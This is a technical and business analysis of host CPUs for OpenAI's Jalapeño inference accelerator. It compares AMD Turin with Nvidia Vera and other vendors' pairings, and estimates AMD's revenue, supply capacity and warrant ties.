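Ho's distinction between standalone Vera and Vera in general therefore fits the record well. His qualifier "a little bit" is also fair, because operators had been running the same silicon in NVL72 racks since July at the latest, and finding any processor faults there would have helped Nvidia improve the standalone product too. Vera lacked time in other companies' servers, but it was starting to gain that within weeks.

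The gap was much larger when OpenAI was preparing the first Jalapeño systems. Its first standalone Vera system arrived six months after tape-out, too late for the chip's early tests.

### The case for Vera

Large customers did not share OpenAI's caution, or at least had different needs. Karan Batta, who leads product management at Oracle's cloud business, said Oracle planned to deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Vera processors beginning in 2026, according to Machine Herald. A cloud company would be unlikely to plan such a large deployment of a processor it expected to be unreliable.

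However, Oracle, the customer with the largest announced plan for Vera, apparently still wanted x86 hosts for some Nvidia GPUs. The web address of Roach's October article refers to planned Oracle clusters in which Rubin GPUs have dual Xeon 6 hosts.

Other customers chose Vera for running AI agents, the work Nvidia designed it to do. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, was adopting it for coding agents in March. In July, the AI search company Perplexity said it would run its agents' workloads on Vera (Constantin, 2026, *Perplexity signs up for Nvidia’s Vera CPU*). Running agents' tools is a less risky first use for a new server than hosting Jalapeño chips. If a server running tools fails, the operator can rerun its programs on another, whereas a failed Jalapeño host stops eight accelerators.

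The summary of Nvidia's May announcement includes OpenAI among the laboratories "planning to adopt" Vera, but the main text describes the same companies as "exploring" it, and Anthropic as evaluating it. That summer, *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* (Liang, 2026) still described large-scale adoption by cloud providers as a condition Nvidia had to meet before it could challenge Intel and AMD.

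### How fast is Vera?

In March, Nvidia advertised Vera as 50 percent faster than traditional CPUs and twice as efficient. By the end of May, Nvidia claimed that Vera completes tasks 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors. It didn't name the comparison processor in either announcement, so the figures don't show how Vera compares with any particular Turin model.

Results from outside Nvidia are also favourable, but most of them reached the public through Nvidia:

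- Redpanda, a company that makes software for streaming data, measured delays up to 5.5 times shorter than on other systems it had tested. It did not name those systems in its statement.
- The Texas Advanced Computing Center ran six scientific programs and described the early results as impressive, without giving numbers.
- Phoronix, a site that specialises in open-source benchmarks, found Vera fastest overall at compiling code and at running Python, Java and databases. This is Nvidia's account of the results, and its announcement gives no scores.

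The test by Tom's Hardware is more independent because the site ran its own benchmarks on a local Vera server. Roach's headline reports a "massive" lead in memory bandwidth over a server with two Xeon 6 processors, which is plausible given Vera's specifications. But a memory test measures how quickly a processor can move data, which gives little indication of how quickly it would tokenize prompts or schedule requests.

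There appears to be no published test of Vera as the host for a non-Nvidia accelerator. Ho's remark does not conflict with these results because he was talking about readiness, and a processor can be the fastest on the market while its servers are still too new for a cautious buyer.

### Would Vera have suited Jalapeño?

Much of Vera's advantage comes from NVLink-C2C, its link to Nvidia's GPUs, which is about 14 times as fast as a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link. Jalapeño connects to its host through PCIe, so it cannot use NVLink-C2C. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion lets other companies' accelerators join its systems, but OpenAI would have to design it into a future chip.

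The table compares a host with two Veras to a host with two 128-core EPYC 9755 processors. The 9755 is one of the Turin models that OpenAI may be using.

| Per two-processor host | Turin (EPYC 9755) | Vera | Effect on Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores per Jalapeño chip | 32 | 22 | Both well above the eight suggested for GPU servers |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.15 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | No faster transfers to the chips, whose links carry about 0.5 TB/s in total |
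| Memory bandwidth per core | 4.5 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | Could speed up some work on the host itself |
| Fast link to Nvidia GPUs | None | 1.8 TB/s per processor | None |

Moving a KV cache back from host memory would take as long with Vera, because the PCIe links are already the bottleneck. Memory capacity would not be a problem with either processor. A rack that NVIDIA announced in November for scientific computing has 192 Veras and about 300 terabytes of memory, or roughly 1.6 terabytes per processor. Two Veras would have about twice the memory of a Jalapeño host, if the reported 1.5 terabytes is the total for each host.

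Faster cores could help more when prompts are long and mostly cached. Chung and colleagues found that tokenizing could take about 80 percent of the wait for the first token in such cases. If Vera's cores tokenized 50 percent faster than Turin's, that wait would fall by about 27 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it applies Nvidia's general claim to a task Nvidia did not test and uses the most favourable case from a study of GPU servers. The difference would be much smaller for short prompts.

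Vera might also save power, but almost certainly less than about 10 percent of the rack pair's total. That figure assumes that Nvidia's claim of double efficiency applies to the entire host rack, cutting its power from 31 kilowatts to 15.5, but changing the processor would not halve the power of the drives, fans and network cards. A 10 percent saving would raise Jalapeño's estimated lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 from 1.24-fold to 1.37-fold.

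It is less certain whether Vera has enough PCIe lanes. A Jalapeño host may need 160 lanes for its accelerators, drives and network ports, and Nvidia's launch announcements don't include Vera's lane count. If two Veras have too few, the tray would need PCIe switches or a different layout.

These possible gains are real but would hardly have justified another new component in the first systems. They could matter more once Jalapeño is reliable.

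### What has happened since Ho's remark

Nvidia does not appear to have replied to Ho publicly. The closest it came was in its quarterly results on 17 November, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces. There, Nvidia listed OpenAI, Meta, CoreWeave and others as "building with NVIDIA Vera CPUs", joining Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and SpaceX's AI business.

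This describes OpenAI's involvement more strongly than "exploring" did in May, but it does not contradict Ho. Nvidia gives no details of what OpenAI is building. The most likely use is running agents' tools, since a reference design in the same results uses Vera Rubin systems for model inference and standalone Vera CPUs for agents' programs. OpenAI could use Vera for that and still keep Turin as Jalapeño's host processor.

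Sales figures do not show how widely customers have adopted the standalone version. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue for the year. Channel Dive attributed all of it to Vera, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia later clarified that the figure also includes Grace and processors inside GPU systems. According to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, Nvidia is on track to deliver four million Vera processors in its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in January 2027, but that number does not count standalone processors separately either.

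By coincidence, Vera Rubin systems also brought in $20 billion during the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is almost a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it confirms that Vera was shipping in large numbers inside Nvidia's own racks. But the figure covers whole systems, most of whose value lies in the GPUs, so it is weak evidence about the market for standalone servers.

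Some standalone products were not yet available in mid-November. Nvidia described its scientific rack as "coming" from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, although the German climate computing centre DKRZ had already chosen Vera for its next supercomputer.

OpenAI will probably gain experience with Vera whatever it does with Jalapeño. Jalapeño is not designed to train models, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, as Axios pointed out in August, and every Vera Rubin rack it uses will have Vera as the host. That dependence also gave Ho a reason to be tactful about Nvidia. His "a little bit behind" may have been a polite description of a larger gap, at least when OpenAI had to choose.

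## How do other AI systems pair CPUs with accelerators?

Every Vera Rubin NVL72 rack comes with Nvidia's CPU, even if the buyer designs its own. Amazon, for example, makes a server processor called Graviton, but *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) reports that its cloud division, AWS, began offering these racks to all customers on 1 December. Google, Microsoft and AMD also pair their own accelerators with their own CPUs. OpenAI uses the older arrangement, pairing its own accelerator with another company's CPU.

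The table compares Jalapeño with current systems whose host processor is known. A dash marks a detail missing from the published descriptions used here.

| System | Host CPU | Same designer as the accelerator? | Accelerators per CPU | Link | Host memory per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño | AMD Turin | No | 4 | PCIe 5 | About 190 GB |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | Nvidia Grace | Yes | 2 | NVLink-C2C | About 240 GB |
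| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Nvidia Vera | Yes | 2 | NVLink-C2C | Up to 750 GB |
| Nvidia eight-GPU servers | Intel Xeon or AMD EPYC | No | 4 | PCIe | Varies |
| AMD Helios | AMD EPYC "Venice" | Yes | – | – | – |
| Google TPU 8i | Google Axion | Yes | 2 | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3, Gen2 | Amazon Graviton (reported) | Yes | Probably 4 | – | 192 GiB |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Microsoft Cobalt 200 | Yes | 4 | – | – |

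Nvidia's memory figures are each rack's total CPU memory (17 terabytes for GB300 and up to 54 for Vera Rubin) divided by its 72 GPUs. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* describes a server blade with four Maia 200 accelerators and one Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own Arm processor. Microsoft's *Maia 200* confirms that each tray has four accelerators.

The table leaves out Meta's current accelerators, the MTIA series, because Meta doesn't name their host processor.

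All the ratios count packages, the complete units that go into a server, and some packages contain more than one compute die. 3DTested lists 144 compute dies for the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack, while a Jalapeño package has one. Counting dies instead would give four per CPU in both systems.

Power ratings also suggest that Jalapeño does not have unusually few host CPUs. Each CPU hosts four Jalapeño chips rated at 700 watts each, for a total of 2,800 watts. The total is the same for a CPU that hosts two GB300 GPUs rated at 1,400 watts each.

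### Google's switch from x86 to its own CPU

Google used x86 hosts for its TPUs until the eighth generation, which it announced in April 2026. The new hosts use Axion, Google's own Arm processor, so Google changed both its supplier and its instruction set (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

Google has given two reasons for pairing its eighth-generation TPUs with its own Axion CPUs. First, slow data preparation on the host was holding up the accelerators. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Axion has enough computing capacity for preprocessing and coordination to keep the TPUs from stalling. Second, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*, designing both processors lets Google optimize "the full system, not just the chip".

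The first reason supports using a stronger host more than it supports using one of Google's own. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, each server for the TPU 8i, the inference version, also has twice as many CPU hosts as before. Google could have relieved much of the bottleneck by doubling the number of x86 processors. Google claims up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, but that figure doesn't separate Axion's contribution from that of the other changes.

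ServeTheHome reports two TPU 8i chips for each Axion CPU. Google doubled the number of hosts per server, so if its earlier servers also had four chips each, they had one host for every four chips, the same ratio as Jalapeño. That could be a warning for OpenAI, because Google decided its old hosts were too slow. But Google sells TPUs to many customers for both training and inference, and training requires much more data preparation. Jalapeño's hosts mainly tokenize text and manage caches.

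Google is also reducing how much data passes through the host. On the TPU 8t, the version for training, data can travel from the network or storage directly to the accelerator's memory, bypassing the CPU and its DRAM. Gupta and Mugazambi say the direct route from storage doubles the bandwidth for large transfers.

Meta's MTIA 300, an accelerator for training the models that recommend posts and videos, has its network interfaces inside the chip package, so traffic between accelerators doesn't cross PCIe (Meta, 2026). The host copies a complete set of communication instructions into the accelerator's memory and then isn't involved in carrying them out. This resembles OpenAI's gigakernel, except that Meta applies the idea only to communication.

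### How much faster is a closer link?

A company that designs both the CPU and the accelerator can give them a connection that no standard processor supports. Nvidia, for example, connects each Vera CPU to two Rubin GPUs over a link that carries about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each GPU gets about 450 gigabytes per second when both are busy, compared with about 63 for a Jalapeño chip if its cable has 16 lanes.

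| | Jalapeño with Turin | Rubin with Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed per accelerator, one way | 63 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Time to return a 7 GB KV cache | 0.11 s | 0.016 s |
| Host memory per accelerator | About 190 GB | Up to 750 GB |

A user who returns to a 100,000-token conversation with DeepSeek R1 probably wouldn't notice the tenth of a second that Nvidia's link saves. A coding agent that makes hundreds of short tool calls might lose a minute or so if the server moved its cache out of HBM and back each time. Better software could avoid many of those transfers by leaving the cache in HBM during short pauses.

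The extra memory may matter more than the speed, because having four times as much host memory per accelerator lets a Vera Rubin rack keep more inactive conversations close to the GPUs. OpenAI could narrow the memory gap by putting larger memory modules in its Turin servers.

Even with Nvidia's link, host memory is too slow to replace HBM. Jalapeño reads its own HBM 34 times as fast as a Rubin GPU can receive data from its host.

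A company that designs both its CPU and its accelerator doesn't necessarily build a special link between them. Nvidia's systems are the only ones in the table with a documented alternative to PCIe. For its next generation, Amazon plans to support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion in both Trainium4 and Graviton, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories*. That could allow a much faster connection between the two chips, but Amazon would depend on Nvidia for the technology. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, as 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reported from Amazon's December conference.

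### Keeping the margin

A company that designs its own CPU also avoids paying a supplier's profit margin on each processor. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, argue that established chip suppliers charge such large markups that Amazon could profitably sell both Trainium and Graviton to outside customers. If the markups are that large, Amazon also saves a lot on the processors it uses itself. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 in 2027.

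The saving has to cover the cost of designing the processor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can spread that cost over the cloud servers they rent to customers, most of which don't use AI accelerators. A company that wanted a CPU only as a host would have to recover the whole cost from those hosts, and a Jalapeño system needs only one CPU for every four accelerators.

OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to the accelerator, the more expensive part of the system. Shan and colleagues attribute some of Jalapeño's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's, and they describe Broadcom's as lower but still high. Designing the CPU as well would have saved less per system than designing the accelerator, and it would have added another new chip to the project.

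### One accelerator with two different hosts

Amazon's Trainium3 probably offers the closest comparison between host CPUs a company buys and ones it designs, because AWS sells the same accelerator in two systems. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* gives the sizes of both systems but doesn't name their CPUs. A table from 3DTested lists Intel's Xeon for one system and Amazon's own Graviton for the other. The CPU names are less certain than the other details, because the same table makes an obvious mistake by pairing an older Trn2 system with Trainium3 chips.

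| | Trn3 Gen1 | Trn3 Gen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported host CPU | Intel Xeon | Amazon Graviton |
| Trainium3 chips per server | 16 | 4 |
| Trainium3 chips in the full system | 64 | 144 |
| Virtual CPUs per chip | 12 | 16 |
| Host memory per chip | 128 GiB | 192 GiB |

AWS measures processing capacity in virtual CPUs. An Intel core usually counts as two because it can run two tasks at once, while a Graviton core counts as one. If 3DTested is right about the processors, each accelerator went from about six Intel cores to 16 Graviton cores. Chung and colleagues measured slowdowns on GPU servers with fewer than four to eight cores per GPU. Six is within that range, and 16 is well above it.

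Each Gen2 server has 64 virtual CPUs, which one processor could easily provide, so the first table gives four accelerators per CPU as the probable ratio.

OpenAI's Jalapeño hosts most likely have 192 gibibytes of memory per accelerator, the same as Gen2 and more than Gen1.

The two systems also suggest that a company can start with a bought CPU and later replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon also changed much of the surrounding server when it switched CPUs, though, reducing the number of accelerators from 16 to four.

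### What buyers of standard processors get

The main benefit of a standard host is the choice of processor, which is clearest in servers with eight Nvidia GPUs. Manufacturers sell these servers with either Intel or AMD processors, so customers can choose based on price, availability or what their technicians already know. AMD could test EPYC against Xeon for its marketing only because the same GPUs work with both. In exchange for this choice, buyers accept PCIe's lower speed.

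Jalapeño's hosts follow this pattern almost exactly. The industry had already used their ratio of one CPU to four accelerators for years.

Meta made its own accelerator, MTIA, before OpenAI did. SemiAnalysis describes the first version as a small card in a server with an Intel processor. Each server had 12 accelerators and 96 gigabytes of host memory, or 8 gigabytes per accelerator. The whole system drew 780 watts, less than a single Jalapeño chip draws with its share of the rack's equipment.

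Meta's 12 accelerators shared 24 lanes of third-generation PCIe, which provide roughly 24 gigabytes per second in each direction. When all 12 were busy, each got about 2 gigabytes per second, a thirtieth of what a Jalapeño chip probably gets. Meta could accept this slow link partly because the chips were small and ran recommendation models, which have different needs from large language models.

The ratio of CPUs to accelerators can vary with the workload. Meta's later MTIA 300 has one CPU for each accelerator, and Meta uses the extra CPU capacity to run part of the optimizer, which updates a model's weights during training. Jalapeño does no training, so OpenAI doesn't need that many CPUs.

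Meta returned to inference with the MTIA 400 and put four of the accelerators in each tray. According to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip connects to its host through sixth-generation PCIe, which is twice as fast per lane as Jalapeño's fifth-generation link. A faster interface would not have helped Jalapeño, because Turin also supports PCIe only up to the fifth generation.

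### How unusual is Jalapeño's arrangement?

Companies normally connect their first accelerator to a purchased CPU over PCIe. Google's first TPU was a PCIe card for inference and Meta's first MTIA was also a card, so both companies could add the chips to familiar kinds of servers. Google then kept using x86 hosts for six more generations. Two companies are a small sample, and both projects succeeded and lasted long enough for outsiders to document them, but the advantages of a familiar host apply to almost any newcomer.

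OpenAI differed from these examples by starting with full racks instead of a few cards in an ordinary server, and by putting the hosts in a separate rack. Nvidia and Microsoft put the CPU in the same tray as the accelerators, and the descriptions of the other systems in the table don't mention a separate host rack.

OpenAI was probably not the first to separate host processors from accelerators by running PCIe cables between trays, since photographs of Amazon's Trainium2 servers show external PCIe ports. Meta gets some of the flexibility of separate racks in another way. It says in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all use the same chassis, rack and network, so it can install a new accelerator without redesigning everything around it.

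AMD's Helios, which competes with Nvidia's racks, holds 72 GPUs and their CPUs in one double-wide rack. OpenAI uses about the same floor space for two racks containing 128 smaller accelerators and their hosts. AMD expected large-scale deployments of Helios to begin in the second half of 2026.

The two designs differ most in maintenance. AMD built the power, cooling and network connections into the Helios rack so that a technician can replace a tray without reconnecting cables. Jalapeño's front cables make its trays slower to remove, which will matter more as OpenAI goes from a few test systems to hundreds of racks.

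## What is the choice worth to AMD, and could AMD lose the place?

Hundreds of racks would need thousands of Turin processors. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed to financial analysts in November that OpenAI had selected Turin as the host for its first custom accelerators, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Neither company has disclosed the number of processors or their price, but the power figures for Jalapeño's racks allow a rough estimate.

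### How many processors would OpenAI need?

A rack pair draws about 161 kilowatts and contains 32 Turin processors. The table applies those figures to the 100 megawatts that Shan and colleagues gave as OpenAI's next goal, the 300 megawatts OpenAI has reportedly discussed with SB Energy, and one gigawatt.

| Power for Jalapeño racks | Rack pairs | Jalapeño chips | Turin CPUs | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
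| 100 MW | 620 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 15 PB |
| 300 MW | 1,860 | 240,000 | 60,000 | 45 PB |
| 1 GW | 6,200 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 150 PB |

These numbers hold only if all the electricity goes to the racks and OpenAI keeps the present design. In practice, cooling uses some of the electricity, and a data centre has to reserve about 180 kilowatts for each pair. If cooling added a fifth to that, 100 megawatts would power about 460 pairs, with 15,000 processors.

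OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts of computing running on its custom chips by 2029, Axios reported in June. Multiplying the last row by ten would give two million host processors, but the plan covers several generations of chips, and later generations may need fewer host processors per gigawatt. For example, if the second chip draws 700 watts more than Jalapeño and each processor still serves four chips, a gigawatt would hold about 128,000 host processors instead of 200,000.

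### How much could AMD earn?

OpenAI has not named its Turin model, so the next table uses AMD's launch prices for three possibilities.

| Power for Jalapeño racks | EPYC 9335 ($3,178) | EPYC 9755 ($12,984) | EPYC 9965 ($14,813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $64 million | $260 million | $296 million |
| 300 MW | $191 million | $779 million | $889 million |
| 1 GW | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.0 billion |

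The two right-hand columns are more likely, given how much power the hosts draw. OpenAI probably paid less than these October 2024 list prices, though strong demand may have led AMD to offer smaller discounts.

AMD's data-centre revenue was a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier (Dina 2026, *AMD earnings*). The processors for 100 megawatts would bring in about 3 percent of that amount at the 9755's launch price, or 1.5 percent at half that price. AMD would probably receive the money over several quarters.

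The order is somewhat larger relative to AMD's server processor sales alone. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the analysts' call, reports that AMD expected its data-centre AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue only in the fourth quarter. Server CPUs therefore probably brought in at least half of the third quarter's $8.5 billion, or more than $4.2 billion. The processors for 100 megawatts would equal about 6 percent of one quarter's server CPU revenue at that level.

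A gigawatt would be a substantial order even for AMD, but most of the revenue is unlikely to arrive before late 2027, because OpenAI has scheduled most of that year's Jalapeño production for near the end of the year. AMD would be paid a little before the racks go into service, since Celestica or another manufacturer needs the processors to build the trays. By then the order would also be a smaller share of AMD's sales, since Su expects the server CPU business to about double in 2027.

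### A customer that is also a competitor

AMD sells GPUs as well as CPUs to OpenAI. It supplies one CPU for every four accelerators in a Jalapeño system, but both the CPUs and the more expensive accelerators in its own Helios rack. A megawatt of Helios must therefore be worth many times as much to AMD as a megawatt of Jalapeño.

This matters because OpenAI is short of electricity. If it uses a megawatt for Jalapeño that it would otherwise have used for Helios, AMD loses far more in GPU sales than it gains from selling the host processors. If Jalapeño replaces Nvidia systems instead, AMD gains a sale it would not have had. OpenAI's commitment to buy AMD GPUs makes the second case more likely in the near term, but it is not publicly known which machines Jalapeño will displace.

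AMD is also moving closer to Jalapeño's market. Kovar reports that AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which develops specialized chips for fast, efficient inference, and expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026. OpenAI could then be buying host processors from a company that wants to sell it an alternative to Jalapeño.

The publicity may be worth as much to AMD as the early orders, because OpenAI is a prominent example of a company that designs an accelerator but no CPU, and its choice could reassure smaller ones. Such companies are AMD's best prospects, since Google, Microsoft and probably Amazon now use their own Arm processors with their latest accelerators. For the same reason, Su's claim that EPYC's performance and proven ecosystem make it the preferred host for custom accelerators, which 东方财富网 reports she illustrated with OpenAI, is too broad.

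OpenAI also needs CPUs for work other than hosting accelerators. In slides from July, AMD (2026) divides CPU demand into general servers, hosts for GPUs, and servers for "sandboxes", separate environments in which agents run programs. AMD has since introduced Helion, a rack design with room for 144 of its newest processors and no accelerators. About 140 of these racks would contain as many processors as 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. If OpenAI buys CPUs for its agents on a large scale, that business could easily exceed the host business, and AMD would have to compete for it separately.

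### Can AMD supply enough processors?

Demand for AMD's data-centre products exceeded supply in November, according to 东方财富网. AMD was working with suppliers to get more wafers, substrates, memory and advanced packaging. It had already secured enough supply to raise its forecast for server CPU growth in 2027 from more than 70 percent to about 100 percent.

AMD should be able to meet Jalapeño's early needs. Its $4.2 billion in third-quarter server processor sales would represent about 280,000 processors if every one had cost as much as the 9965. The 20,000 needed for 100 megawatts would be 7 percent of that total. Most models cost much less, so AMD must have sold more processors, and the real share would be smaller.

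For a gigawatt of capacity, OpenAI would need 200,000 processors and probably a firm agreement with AMD well in advance. Each missing processor would leave four Jalapeño chips idle, so OpenAI has a practical reason to test a second host processor even if it is happy with Turin.

Memory could be a bigger expense. Every $10 in the price per gigabyte adds about $15,000 to the cost of a host with 1.5 terabytes, or roughly $150 million for 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems.

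Large buyers negotiate memory prices privately, and these have been changing quickly. But it is easy to calculate when the memory would cost more than the processors:

| Two processors per host | Launch price of the pair | Memory price at which 1.5 TB costs the same | Equivalent price of a 64 GB module |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9335 | $6,356 | $4 per GB | $265 |
| EPYC 9755 | $25,968 | $17 per GB | $1,082 |
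| EPYC 9965 | $29,626 | $19 per GB | $1,234 |

Memory could cost more than the processors even at modest memory prices if OpenAI uses a cheap Turin, but only in a severe shortage if it uses a top model. AMD does not benefit from expensive memory. Kovar reports that Su told analysts higher memory and component costs had slowed PC sales. The same costs could lead OpenAI to put less memory in each host.

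The shortage also affects any plan to change processors. Vera hosts use LPDDR5X, so OpenAI could not reuse the DDR5 modules from its Turin hosts and would have to buy new memory.

### What the AMD share warrants mean

OpenAI and AMD signed a much larger agreement in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several years, and AMD planned to begin with a gigawatt of its MI450 series in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares later at a set price, in this case a nominal one. OpenAI earns the right to use them in stages as it takes more GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

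AMD started shipping the MI455X, part of the MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI was among the customers that put their first Helios racks into operation. AMD expects customers to install about 3 gigawatts of its AI systems in 2027, though Kovar does not report how much of that is for OpenAI.

The deliveries also led AMD to record a cost for the warrants. Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026) puts it at $1.097 billion for the warrants held by OpenAI and Meta, which has a similar agreement. That is 66 cents per share, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The cost was non-cash, and readers cannot tell from it how many shares, if any, OpenAI can already buy.

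In *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, Scott (2026) calculated in late November that OpenAI and Meta could each receive AMD shares worth about $72.6 billion. At 160 million shares each, that implies a price of about $454 per share. AMD has since traded above $600, a threshold in Meta's agreement, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. At $600, OpenAI's full allocation would be worth $96 billion.

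The warrants give OpenAI an interest in AMD's share price. No source links them to the choice of Turin.

The AMD shares OpenAI could receive would also have been a weak reason to choose AMD. AMD's quarterly profit of $2.43 billion, or $1.46 per share, implies about 1.66 billion shares. If OpenAI received all 160 million shares, it would own about 9 percent of the enlarged company. So if OpenAI paid AMD $10 million more than a rival would charge for equally good hosts, its share of AMD's extra profit would be less than $1 million. The host order is also too small to affect AMD's share price much directly. At $454 per share, AMD is worth about $750 billion, and 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems would bring it at most about $300 million in revenue.

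The dates weaken the connection further, because OpenAI signed the GPU agreement only a month before it finished Jalapeño's design and may already have chosen Turin by the time it signed. The closer relationship that came with the agreement could still have helped AMD, for example by making it easier to agree on prices or delivery dates.

### OpenAI's ties to Nvidia

OpenAI also has a financial relationship with Nvidia, but in that case the supplier, Nvidia, invests in its customer. In September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI was to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, using Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the deployments progressed.

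In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief confirmed that the original agreement was still not final, and OpenAI was getting its Nvidia systems through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Tom's Hardware reported in early 2026 that Nvidia was moving instead towards a $30 billion stake in OpenAI that did not depend on deployments. The funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia would own a little under 4 percent.

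A stake of that size would give Nvidia a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, but little power over which host processor OpenAI buys. OpenAI's need for Nvidia's GPUs probably gives Nvidia more influence than the stake would. OpenAI wrote in August that it would keep using accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers widely for training and inference. It still chose an AMD host for its own chip, and Ho criticised Vera in public.

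### Has OpenAI chosen a host for its next chip?

OpenAI has not named a host processor for either of the chips that will follow Jalapeño. In August it described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape", but gave no dates. Su's statement about Turin covers only OpenAI's first accelerators.

AMD's place in the first generation looks safe. OpenAI has been testing the chips and Turin hosts together for months, and changing the processor while production increases would mean repeating much of that work for little gain in speed or efficiency.

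AMD's position is much less secure after that. Turin's main advantage was familiarity, and rival processors will become more familiar with time. The separate host rack also makes the processor easier to replace. OpenAI has shown that it will use a new supplier when it sees an advantage. Wccftech reported that OpenAI runs one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras chips because they respond quickly.

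These are the main alternatives to Turin and what OpenAI would have to change to use each one:

| Host processor | Host software | Host tray | Link to the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice | Existing x86 programs should run after testing | New board | PCIe, faster only if the accelerator supports a newer version |
| Nvidia Vera | OpenAI rebuilds and tests it for Arm | New board and a different type of memory | PCIe, or NVLink if OpenAI designs it into the accelerator |
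| Arm AGI CPU | OpenAI rebuilds and tests it for Arm | New board | Presumably PCIe |

### Venice, the next EPYC

Venice is the easiest replacement because it comes from the same supplier and uses the same instruction set. In its July slides, AMD lists up to 512 threads (tasks the processor can run at once) for Venice, compared with 384 for Turin. AMD gives Venice's memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, 2.6 times Turin's, and estimates 1.8 times Turin's performance on SPECint, a test of ordinary computing.

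As with Vera, the extra memory bandwidth would not speed up transfers to today's Jalapeño chips. It also almost certainly requires more memory channels than Turin has, so the host tray would need a new board.

The higher core count could matter more, because one Venice might be able to replace two Turins. Venice has up to 256 cores with two threads each, the same as two EPYC 9755 Turins. That is 32 cores for each of the eight accelerators a host serves. If AMD's estimate is right, one Venice would do about 90 percent of the work of two top Turin models.

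A single processor would also need enough PCIe lanes, and eight 16-lane cables would use all 128 lanes on one Turin. Sixth-generation PCIe would need only half as many lanes, which would solve the problem if both Venice and OpenAI's next accelerator supported it. AMD could then remain the supplier but sell OpenAI half as many processors, though probably at a higher price each.

Venice is not yet more mature than Vera. AMD began shipping it for revenue only in the third quarter of 2026, and server makers expected to have their first systems ready in the fourth. Standalone Vera systems reached OpenAI in May. If OpenAI had applied Ho's test in October, it would have rejected Venice too.

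That should change before OpenAI needs large numbers of hosts for another chip. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20 percent more than for Turin, and cloud companies plan to offer Venice to customers in early 2027. AMD may also have a second candidate from the same generation, an EPYC processor called "Verano". A photograph in Dina's article shows Su holding one at an industry conference in October.

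### A more mature Vera

Vera's lack of maturity will probably stop being a problem for Nvidia. By 2027, the processor will have run in large numbers of servers, including those in Vera Rubin racks that OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's engineers will know how it behaves and what tends to fail.

The remaining obstacle is that OpenAI cannot use Vera's fast NVLink connection until it builds NVLink into an accelerator. The second-generation chip may already be too far along to add it, so the third is a more realistic opportunity.

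NVLink would also make the accelerator depend on Nvidia's technology. OpenAI has said it wants to keep a choice of suppliers, so it would need a large performance gain to justify that dependence.

### Arm's own processor

Arm designs the instruction set that Vera uses and licenses its technology to other chipmakers. It now also offers its own server processor, the AGI CPU, where "AGI" refers to artificial general intelligence but is only a brand. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt és profitugrást jelentett az AMD* (2026) links to an October report that Arm had presented a new version, and Arm has doubled its revenue forecast for the product, according to a Wccftech headline.

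Arm may be connected to Jalapeño. Press reports in 2025 said it was designing a CPU to go with OpenAI's chip. SoftBank controls Arm and is a major investor in OpenAI, which gives Arm and OpenAI a commercial reason to work together. The use of Turin shows that no Arm processor was ready, or attractive enough, for the first systems. The Arm CPU may have been meant for a later generation, or the plans may have changed.

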